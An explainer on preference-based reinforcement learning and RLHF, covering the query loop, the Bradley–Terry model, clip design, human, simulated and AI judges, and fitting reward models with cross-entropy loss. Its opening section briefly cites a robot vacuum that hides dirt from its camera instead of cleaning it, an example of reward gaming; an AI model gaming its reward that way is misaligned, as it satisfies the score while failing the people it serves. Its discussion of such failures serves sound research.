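# Learning policies from an expert's pairwise comparisons, with and without reinforcement learning in the query loop

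## Learning what an expert wants by asking for comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns how to behave from an expert's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The expert watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two replies to the same question, and picks the better one, without giving the program a score to maximise or a demonstration to copy. After enough comparisons, anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands, the program should behave more as the expert wants. Researchers developed the approach on small control problems and simulated robots, and a version of it later helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

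A designer can tell a machine what to do by writing a formula that scores its behaviour, but this often fails. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four problems. A robot vacuum cleaner that scores points when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. The formula usually has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these purposes conflict. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle one, so the designer has to make up a finite penalty. And when several things matter at once, someone must decide how much weight to give each, often without knowing the right weights.

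Demonstrations, an alternative to comparisons, work only where someone can demonstrate the task well, and the learner then struggles to do better than its teacher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For some machines, a demonstration is hardly possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) mentions robots with many joints and a very non-human body. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gives the example of robot swarms, where the expert knows what the whole swarm should do but can neither show one robot its part nor write a score for it.

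Such an expert can usually still recognise good behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip. In less than an hour, an evaluator answered about 900 questions, each asking which of two clips looked more like a backflip. The robot needed about 70 hours of simulated practice, but the evaluator had to watch only a tiny part of it. The team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, and the robot trained on that formula did a backflip too, but less elegantly. The example covers only one trick, and the team itself judged the elegance, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

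### States, policies and returns

Suppose a robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed and where the walls and people are. An *action* is something the robot can do at one step, such as driving forward, turning or braking. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance. For example, in front of a closed door the robot might brake 70% of the time and turn 30% of the time. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, which a human expert sees as a clip.

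A *reward* is a number attached to each step. The *return* of a trajectory or segment τ is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step t. Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward in an hour. Christiano and colleagues leave the discount out when they compare clips of a second or two.

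*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to raise the expected return. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to more reward. Usually the designer supplies the reward function. In the preference-based setting, the states, actions and physics of the corridor stay the same, but the agent receives no rewards and can question an expert instead.

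The same terms apply to a language model in a simpler form. In the usual set-up, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the episode ends after that reply. The return is therefore a single score for the reply.

Now suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for every metre it travels and loses c for every bump, but has not been given the value of c. The expert, an office manager, may not be able to name a figure either, but can watch two clips and say which is better. In clip A the robot covers 4 metres and bumps into something once, so the return is 4 − c. In clip B it covers 2 metres and touches nothing, so the return is 2. The difference is 2 − c, so A is the better clip if c is less than 2, and B is better if c is greater than 2.

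### From a difference in return to a probability

A perfectly consistent expert would always pick the clip with the higher return. Real experts hesitate, miss things and contradict themselves, mostly when the two clips are close. Nearly all the methods therefore treat the answer as partly random. The standard assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

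$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(R(A) - R(B))\big)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the expert prefers A to B. If c = 0.5, the difference in return is 1.5 and the expert picks A with probability 0.82. If c = 2, the clips are equally good and the probability is 0.5. If c = 4, it is 0.12. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. A difference in return of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of about 260 Elo points.

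The learner applies the formula in reverse to infer the returns from the expert's answers. If the expert judged many pairs like this one and picked the A-type clip 82% of the time, the difference in return would have to be about log(0.82/0.18), or 1.5, which puts c at 0.5. The learner can infer much less from a single answer. A vote for A has probability 0.82 if c is 0.5 and 0.27 if c is 3, so one such vote makes 0.5 about three times as likely relative to 3 as it was before, but doesn't rule out 3.

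The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If both clips also earned 10 for a delivered parcel, the 10 would cancel, and we could learn nothing about it from the expert's answers. The size of the rewards also affects how consistent the model predicts the expert will be. Multiplying the rewards by 10, so that the robot earns 10 per metre instead of 1 and loses 5 per bump instead of 0.5, leaves the best policy unchanged. But it raises the difference between the clips to 15, so the model predicts that the expert will almost never pick B. A reward function fitted to real answers therefore combines what the expert wants with how reliably the expert's answers reflect it.

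The learner does not always need a precise estimate of c. If the robot's only choice is between a 4-metre dash with one bump and a 2-metre crawl with none, any estimate below 2 leads it to choose the dash, so distinguishing 0.5 from 1.5 would not change its behaviour. Akrour and colleagues make this point central to their approach, treating an accurate estimate of the return only as a means to a good policy. Questions that would sharpen the estimate without changing what the robot does waste the expert's effort.

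### The loop

Most methods go round the same loop, and each pass is a *round*.

1. **Produce behaviour.** The robot runs its current policy, which at the start may be random, and stores the trajectories.
2. **Choose a query.** The learner picks two clips from the store, either at random or by a rule that favours pairs whose answer would be informative.
3. **Get the answer.** The expert picks A or B. Some set-ups also accept "equally good" or "cannot compare".
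4. **Refit.** The learner adjusts its model to account for all the answers so far. For the delivery robot, the estimate of c moves.
5. **Improve the policy.** Reinforcement learning, or some other search, looks for a policy with a high return under the refitted model, and the next round starts from that policy.

Papers divide the loop differently. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes four steps, with no separate step for choosing clips, because the robot demonstrates one new policy at a time and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two alternating phases, reward learning and reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues run the parts in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while the human answers.

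Every method needs step 3 and some form of step 4. The other steps are optional, at least after the first round. A learner can pick its queries at random, so that step 2 involves no real choice. It can collect all its behaviour at the start and never return to step 1. It can also skip step 5 if what it fits in step 4 is already a policy.

That last option separates two kinds of method. A *query-only method* fits the policy to the answers and runs no reinforcement learning. For the delivery robot, this could mean adjusting the policy until it is more likely to produce the clips the expert preferred than the ones the expert rejected, without writing down a value for c. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) presents an early query-only method. In language modelling, Lambert uses the name direct alignment algorithms for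 methods that adjust the model on the preference data itself, without a separate *reward model*, a function that scores each step or reply. A *query-plus-RL method* first fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to optimise the score. It may do so once, after the last answer, or between rounds.

A separate choice is where the clips come from. With *fixed queries*, every clip comes from behaviour that the learner collected once, at the start. With *refreshed queries*, the learner keeps adding clips of its current policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, call these *offline* and *online* data collection, and they explain why the difference could matter. A reward model trained only on the starting policy's output must later score the output of a policy that has changed considerably. For example, if every early clip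 shows the delivery robot moving at walking pace, the learner finds out little about what the expert would think of it at full speed, even though a reward of 1 per metre will push it to go that fast.

Collecting new comparisons during training requires the expert to stay available throughout. Ziegler and colleagues paused training whenever the human labels fell behind, and they note that offline collection was much simpler. In their experiments, collecting labels during training improved text summarisation but made no clear difference on simpler style tasks.

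The two choices are independent. Wilson and colleagues refresh their queries without reinforcement learning. They draw policies that the answers so far make plausible, run them, and ask about the resulting clips. A laboratory can also collect one batch of comparisons, fit a reward model, and run reinforcement learning on it without collecting more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fall between these cases. They note that they could repeat their collecting and training indefinitely, but most of their comparisons used replies from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and only some used replies from later models.

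### Where the methods and their names come from

Researchers had already let people train agents with numerical rewards when two groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Akrour and colleagues had an expert rank a robot's demonstrations. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) ranked the actions available in a given state, but Wilson and colleagues observe that it computed those rankings from a known reward instead of asking an expert. In 2012 both Akrour's group and Wilson's added rules for choosing the next query, and Akrour and colleagues needed only a couple of dozen rankings on two small test problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks, training agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback*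 (2020) reported machine summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written reference summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred the replies of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original model with 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in nearly the same way, followed later in 2022. Training now combines comparisons with other methods. Lambert places comparisons beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming where a program can check the answer.

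The field has two overlapping names. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (PbRL) is the older. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) came into use around 2021 and at first meant the same thing. Kaufmann and colleagues now treat RLHF as the wider term because it also covers numerical ratings, corrections and comments in plain language, whereas PbRL covers only relative judgements such as comparisons and rankings. They acknowledge that usage is inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues' paper, which people routinely cite as the founding work of RLHF, uses the name PbRL, and some authors reserve PbRL for methods that learn a policy directly.

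Robotics papers still use the older name. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, use it for learning policies from human comparisons of trajectories, without a hand-made reward or demonstrations. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) also uses it, although a model that can interpret images answers the queries instead of a human.

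## What to show the expert, and who answers

In each query, the expert compares two actions, two states or two trajectories. In an action comparison, the expert chooses whether the delivery robot should turn left or drive straight on at a junction. In a state comparison, the expert chooses which of two situations is better to be in, such as waiting by the lift with a full load or standing empty in the post room. In a trajectory comparison, the expert sees two runs, or clips from them, and chooses the one that went better.

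Wirth and colleagues explain that these options divide the work between expert and algorithm differently. To say that turning left is better, the office manager has to foresee where each turn will eventually lead. If the manager can do that, the algorithm only has to take the preferred action in each state and generalise to states the manager wasn't asked about. If the manager judges just the next moment, the answers are hard to combine, because each applies to one junction and doesn't show how to trade a smooth turn now against a crowded corridor later. State comparisons are slightly easier for the expert, who no longer compares actions but must still guess what will follow from each state. The algorithm then has to learn which actions lead to the better states.

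Most methods ask the expert to compare trajectories. These comparisons are the easiest to answer because the expert sees what happened instead of predicting it. But the algorithm then has to work out which steps led to the preference, a problem called *temporal credit assignment*. If the manager prefers a slow clip without a bump to a fast clip with one, the answer doesn't show that the bump was the reason. The manager might instead dislike speed, or the left-hand wall. Only further comparisons, with speed, walls and bumps in other combinations, can separate these explanations.

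### Clips that start in different places

If both clips start from the same state, any difference between them comes from what the robot did, or from chance. If one starts in an empty corridor and the other in a crowd, the manager may prefer one because of where it started rather than what the robot did. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. Wilson and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming they could reset the simulator to any state.

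Christiano and colleagues did not use resets, so their clips generally began in different states, but their agents still learned. The Bradley–Terry model allows this as long as the expert judges a clip only by the rewards inside it. Under that assumption, mixed starting states can even help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between arbitrary trajectories rule out more reward functions than demonstrations or corrections, which only relate trajectories with the same start. For example, if the robot can't cross from the east wing to the west wing, comparing runs with the same start will never show which wing the manager would rather have it in.

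The proof assumes the answers are free of error, and people may not judge clips in the way it requires. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, discuss work suggesting that people instead respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best the robot could have done. A manager who thinks this way might prefer 2 metres of skilful driving through a crowd to 4 careless metres down an empty corridor. An algorithm that uses only the rewards inside the clips would then draw the wrong conclusion about distance. The two ways of judging are less likely to conflict when the clips share a common start, so a common start is the safer choice when the simulator permits it.

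### Ties and pairs the expert cannot compare

Christiano and colleagues let the expert pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. They stored a choice as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each, and they discarded the pairs that the expert couldn't compare. For the earlier pair, 4 metres with one bump against 2 metres with none, a tie is evidence that the penalty for a bump, c, is close to 2, while "cannot compare" is no evidence about c.

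An expert may be unable to compare two clips when several things matter and neither clip is better on all of them. A single return cannot represent this judgement, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Some of the methods that Wirth and colleagues survey treat both replies as even odds, which in this example would wrongly pull the estimate of c towards 2.

People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators judged aesthetic quality, one person never called a tie and another called one for 25.7% of pairs. Annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers written by language models. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they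 agreed well. Anyone who lets experts call ties should therefore explain when to do so.

### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues showed clips of 1 to 2 seconds, and their contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to answer. Each experiment with human answers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The team chose this clip length after trying others. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time understanding the situation, so a shorter clip saved them little. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the team aimed for the shortest length at which this growth had begun. On the simulated robots, they also tried single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same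 results.

The best clip length depends on the task. Longer Atari clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context. The agent trained on human answers failed to beat the first level of Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of that game were confusing. Akrour and colleagues had asked about whole trajectories instead. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group did, but used less than ten times as much human time.

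### Comparisons or scores

An expert could also give each clip a score. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To test how the choice affected learning, they had a program answer the queries, either by comparing two clips or by reporting each clip's exact total reward. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information. This is probably because rewards on these tasks vary greatly in size, which makes them hard for a network to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the network to get the order right. On Atari, the team had removed that difficulty by reducing each reward to little more than its sign. There the two kinds of answer gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. Since a program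 gave the answers, the experiment tested how well a network learns from each kind, not how well people provide them.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* measured agreement among human annotators. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored single items from 1 to 5. The annotators used the scale very differently. One gave the extreme scores (1 or 5) to 10% of the items, and another gave them to 81%.

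The case for scores is that comparisons waste some of the expert's effort. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a comparison yields a single bit, requires the expert to watch two clips, and doesn't let the expert say that both are bad. Their method, R4, uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and trains the reward model only to put clips from different classes in the right order. R4 received as many ratings as each of three comparison-based methods received comparisons, so its expert had to watch half as many clips. On six simulated-robot tasks, R4 matched or beat all three, as well as an earlier rating method. It learned significantly faster than all of them on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four.

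A program supplied those ratings too. Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate clips, 100 per task, and the participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But nobody in that study gave comparisons, so it doesn't show that ratings are less tiring. Kharyal's team cites a 2024 study by White and colleagues for that claim. Ratings look like a serious alternative for simulated robots, particularly when a single expert rates consistently. Pooling scores from many people is riskier because they use the numbers so differently.

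### Rankings, strength of preference and remarks in words

Other query formats still use comparisons but collect more information per answer. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) studies choosing the best of several trajectories, ranking them, and marking on a scale how much better one is than another. A ranking of four trajectories contains six pairwise comparisons. Because there are 24 possible orders, it can carry up to 4.6 bits, compared with at most one bit for a single pairwise comparison. Wirth and colleagues caution that the expert may not be able to convey the extra information reliably.

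Recent evidence on strength of preference partly supports this caution. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them repeated some of their comparisons three days later. They favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The strength of a preference is therefore some guide to its reliability, although the sample is small. The researchers used only the "much better" answers to test their models.

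The overall figure can also be converted into a difference in return. If a person picks the better reply with probability p, independently each time, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a difference in return of about 1.4. The clips with c = 0.5 in the earlier example were about that far apart.

An expert's remarks could tell the learner *why* one clip is better ("A is faster, but B keeps away from people") and so ease credit assignment. The nearest recent evidence is a simulation study by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. It compared six kinds of answer in ten environments, including "descriptions", which assign a value to a whole group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. These two generally gave the best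 results, and descriptions were also more robust to added errors than ratings or plain comparisons. Other kinds of answer matched or beat plain comparisons across the environments. However, the descriptions were generated by a program, not written as sentences by people. The program sorted the robot's experience into as many as 10,000 groups and attached the average true reward to each. No person could do this by hand, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting real descriptions would be difficult. The study shows that this kind of information would be valuable, but not how to get it from people.

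### Specialists, contractors and AI judges

Christiano and colleagues' contractors knew nothing about the algorithm and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The team compared their answers with those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most Atari games, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. The team suggested possible causes of the gap, including mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and contractors working at uneven rates, which could concentrate the answers on a narrow range of situations.

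People's comparisons sometimes trained the agent better than the program's, even though the program's were perfectly accurate. In the racing game Enduro, the true reward comes from passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by chance. The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent was only getting closer to passing a car, which gave it something to learn from early on.

Specialists disagree with each other too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 specialists compared long research reports written by AI systems, and three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two specialists judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so researchers often convert such figures to *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa was 0.43, ranging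 from 0.35 on the arts to 0.50 on law and regulation. Agreement was much lower in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, where three raters agreed on 57.6% of pairs on average and kappa between two of the raters was slightly below zero.

The rubrics paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the specialists' answers, but this is too low. A model that always predicts the more popular choice will match a randomly chosen specialist more often than another specialist does. If four in five specialists prefer report A, two of them agree 68% of the time, while a model that picks A matches a randomly chosen specialist 80% of the time. With 71.4% agreement between specialists, the ceiling could be as high as about 83%, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the pairs.

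AI judges can answer far more queries than a team of people. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used a large language model as the expert in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, on collections of up to 272,000 prompts. The model scores each reply from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, rather than comparing replies directly, and the reply with the higher average wins. They wanted cheap, repeatable experiments and did not aim to replace human judgement fully.

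How closely AI judges match people varies with the task and the format:

- **Research reports.** In the rubrics paper, a trained model writes criteria for each question, and scoring by those criteria reproduced 65.7% of the specialists' preferences on pairs it had not seen.
- **Robot behaviour.** In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the scores of a small model correlated with human ratings at 0.42 when it judged one item at a time and at 0.55 when it compared two. Every model tested did better with comparisons.
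- **Contested questions.** In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the scores of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, correlated with human scores at 0.43 over 500 items. On the 60% of items that divided the human raters most, the correlation fell to 0.26.

Some of that last drop is probably unavoidable, because people's average scores lie closer together on items that divide them. Stronger judges have appeared since, but no single judge can agree with both sides of a real disagreement. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* handles this sensibly by scoring each AI judge against each of the five people's answers instead of a single official verdict.

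### Simulated experts

Most experiments in control and robotics use a *simulated expert*, a program that answers from a known reward function. It responds instantly and costs nothing, and since the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well the agent has learned. Early work mostly used programs that never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark whose simulated experts have specific faults. They start from a modified Bradley–Terry model:

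$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(R_\gamma(A) - R_\gamma(B))\big)}, \qquad R_\gamma(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here H is the number of steps in the clip, and β sets how consistent the expert is. At β = 0 the expert answers at random, and as β grows, the probability that the expert picks the better clip approaches 1. γ sets how much the expert remembers of the start of the clip. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts for about a third as much as one at the end.

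| Simulated expert | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Answers at random according to the formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips have a low return |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip, with γ = 0.9 |

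Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, so wrong answers hurt more than missing ones. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, probably because Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost the same, which makes a trivial difference look like a real preference.

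Even these faulty simulated experts are simpler than people, because each has one fault at a time and all of them answer from the same reward function, whereas real experts may want different things. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, and they chose to use 4 to 12 rating classes. R4 still worked nearly as well with their ratings as with simulated ones, but this result covers only one method on two tasks. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 that found fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

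### Pairs that are too similar or too different

In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer becomes more reliable as the difference in return grows. This makes sense for clips that are almost identical, but it may fail for clips so unlike each other that the expert has no common ground for judging them. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose an answer model in which both kinds of pair produce unreliable replies. They represent each option as a point in a space of features and assume that the expert has an ideal point in that space. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the squared distances of the options from the ideal, then

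$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma_0 \sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, and $\sigma_0$ sets the overall level of noise. The top of the fraction measures how much closer A is to the ideal. The bottom grows when either option is far from it, on the assumption that people judge distant options less precisely.

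Suppose the office manager's ideal speed for the robot is 1.1 metres per second, and $\sigma_0$ is 0.25. With the logistic function, the model predicts that the manager will pick 1.1 over 0.9 with probability 0.98. Between 1.01 and 0.99, the probability of picking the better speed is only 0.75, because the two look alike. Between 2 and 0, it is also 0.75, because both are far from what the manager wants. Under a model with constant noise, this last pair would be the easiest to answer, since it has the largest difference in squared distance.

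The finding that "slightly better" answers often flip after three days supports the claim about similar pairs, but the claim about very different pairs, though plausible, rests mainly on argument. Nadagouda and colleagues tested their model on synthetic data, on one person's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and on the settings of a simulated robot. On the synthetic data, questions built with the model led to better estimates than an existing method's questions when answers were noisy, and to about equally good estimates when answers were nearly noise-free. These experiments mainly test how well the model helps to choose questions. To test directly whether people become less reliable as options grow further apart, the same people would need to answer the same pairs more than once.

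## Fitting a reward function to the answers

Suppose the learner considers the delivery robot's penalty for a bump, c, equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 5, and the office manager picks clip B (2 metres, no bump) over clip A (4 metres, one bump). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is 0.18 if c is 0.5, 0.50 if c is 2, and 0.95 if c is 5. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each belief by the matching probability and rescales the results to add to 1. The beliefs move from a third each to about 0.11, 0.31 and 0.58.

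This calculation assumes that the manager almost never errs when the clips differ a lot. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip at a roughly constant rate however obvious the right answer is. With that assumption, the three probabilities become 0.21, 0.50 and 0.91, and the beliefs become about 0.13, 0.31 and 0.56. The change is small here, but it matters when the expert makes a blatant mistake. If one clip is better by 10, the probability of a vote for the other is 0.00005 under the plain model, so a single slip could outweigh dozens of sensible answers. With the 10% allowance, the probability never falls below 0.05.

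### The cross-entropy loss

A neural network that scores behaviour has thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, so the learner can't list every possible setting and give each a probability. The usual shortcut is to look for the one setting, θ, that makes the answers collected so far most probable. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual Bradley–Terry probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the best setting into a minimum:

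$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(w_i \succ l_i) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-d_i}\big), \qquad d_i = R_\theta(w_i) - R_\theta(l_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the clip the expert preferred in query $i$, $l_i$ is the other clip, and $d_i$ is the model's predicted return for $w_i$ minus its predicted return for $l_i$. The loss is called the *cross-entropy loss*. A tie is stored as half a vote for each clip, so its loss is lowest when the two predicted returns are equal.

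To fit the network, a program scores every step of both clips, adds up each clip's scores, and compares the predicted probability with the expert's answer. It then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The strength of the shift is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model assigned to the expert's choice. If the current estimate of c is 0.5, the model assigns B a probability of 0.18, so a vote for B pushes c upwards with strength 0.82. If the estimate is already 5, the same vote pushes it with strength 0.05.

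Each comparison raises the score of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers the score of every step in the other clip. Bumps get low scores only because they appear more often in rejected clips than in preferred ones.

### Margins and probits

Earlier methods often used other losses. The *ranking support vector machine* (ranking SVM) uses max(0, 1 − d), which is zero once the preferred clip leads by at least 1 and grows linearly as the lead falls below 1. After the vote for B, every c of 3 or more gives zero loss, and only a built-in preference for small weights favors 3 over 30. According to Wirth and colleagues, Akrour's group used this loss in 2011 and 2012, as did several others. It suits a reward that is a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features, where standard software finds the best weights quickly. But it gives no probabilities, so it doesn't support the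 kind of belief update at the start of this section.

The *probit* likelihood replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution:

$$P(w \succ l) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

This is the right formula if the expert perceives each clip's return with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. It is common with Gaussian processes, described below, because they also work with normal distributions. The two curves are similar for close calls, but the probit punishes surprises much more. This table shows the loss for one answer, with σ = 1:

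| Lead of the preferred clip, d | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, 10% random answers | Ranking SVM | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| −6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 7 | 11.4 |

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for neural networks, including the reward models used to train language assistants. The 10% allowance is an easy way to limit the effect of mistakes when tired or hurried people give the answers.

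### Overfitting and held-out answers

After a single vote for B, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as c rises, so the best-fitting penalty is infinite. A large network has the same problem, because it can usually fit a few hundred answers almost perfectly with some odd scoring rule. *Regularisation* raises the loss for extreme parameters. With 0.05c² added to the loss, the best estimate of c after that vote is about 2.9. This squared term has the same effect as a prior belief that c is normally distributed around zero.

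Setting the strength of the regularisation penalty requires answers that were not used for training. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the answers, about 37%, and adjusted the penalty until the loss on them was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising the training answers, and a lower one suggests that the regularisation is probably too strong. In some tasks they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

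A model that gives every answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so a held-out loss close to that means the model has learned very little. A low held-out loss shows that the model predicts the expert's answers about similar clips, but its scores may still be wrong for behaviour that the policy discovers later.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited answers can leave the reward function ambiguous. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 at every step until it hands over the parcel. A direct route takes 10 steps and returns −10, and a detour takes 15 and returns −15, so the robot should take the direct route. If we add 2 to every step's reward, the direct route returns 10, the detour returns 15, and the best plan is never to deliver. But if every query compares two five-step clips from the middle of a journey, this change raises both clips' totals by 10 and leaves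 their difference the same, so the answers fit both reward functions equally well.

The constant is harmless if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that this is one reason researchers so often fix the length of episodes. In their tests on grid-world tasks that end at a goal, the standard model performed extremely badly until they added a workaround. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, which sets the constant by convention but can't recover its correct value. Clips that include the end of an episode contain information about the correct value, provided the model assigns exactly zero reward to the steps after the end.

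The scale of the reward can't be separated from β, the expert's consistency, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted answers unchanged. This does little harm if the values of metres and bumps are both unknown, since the best policy depends only on their ratio. But a designer who fixes the value of a metre at 1 has to get β right. When the manager picked clip A 82% of the time, the learner assumed that β was 1 and inferred a c of 0.5. With β = 3 it would infer 1.5, and with β = 0.5 it would infer −1, which would mean the manager likes bumps.

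Perfectly consistent answers can be less informative than noisy ones. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An expert who never errs ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the answers don't show which action is better. An expert who sometimes errs will do so more often when two outcomes are closer in value, so the error rates show how large the prize is.

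*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that comparisons based on expected return can't show how widely rewards vary around their average. This ambiguity doesn't matter for most reinforcement learning, which uses only the average.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

A single best-fitting reward function doesn't show which of its scores are well supported and which are guesses. The learner needs to know this to choose useful queries, and can also use it to treat doubtful scores with caution. When c has only three possible values, the learner can compute its exact beliefs in one line of arithmetic. For larger problems, the methods trade accuracy against computing time.

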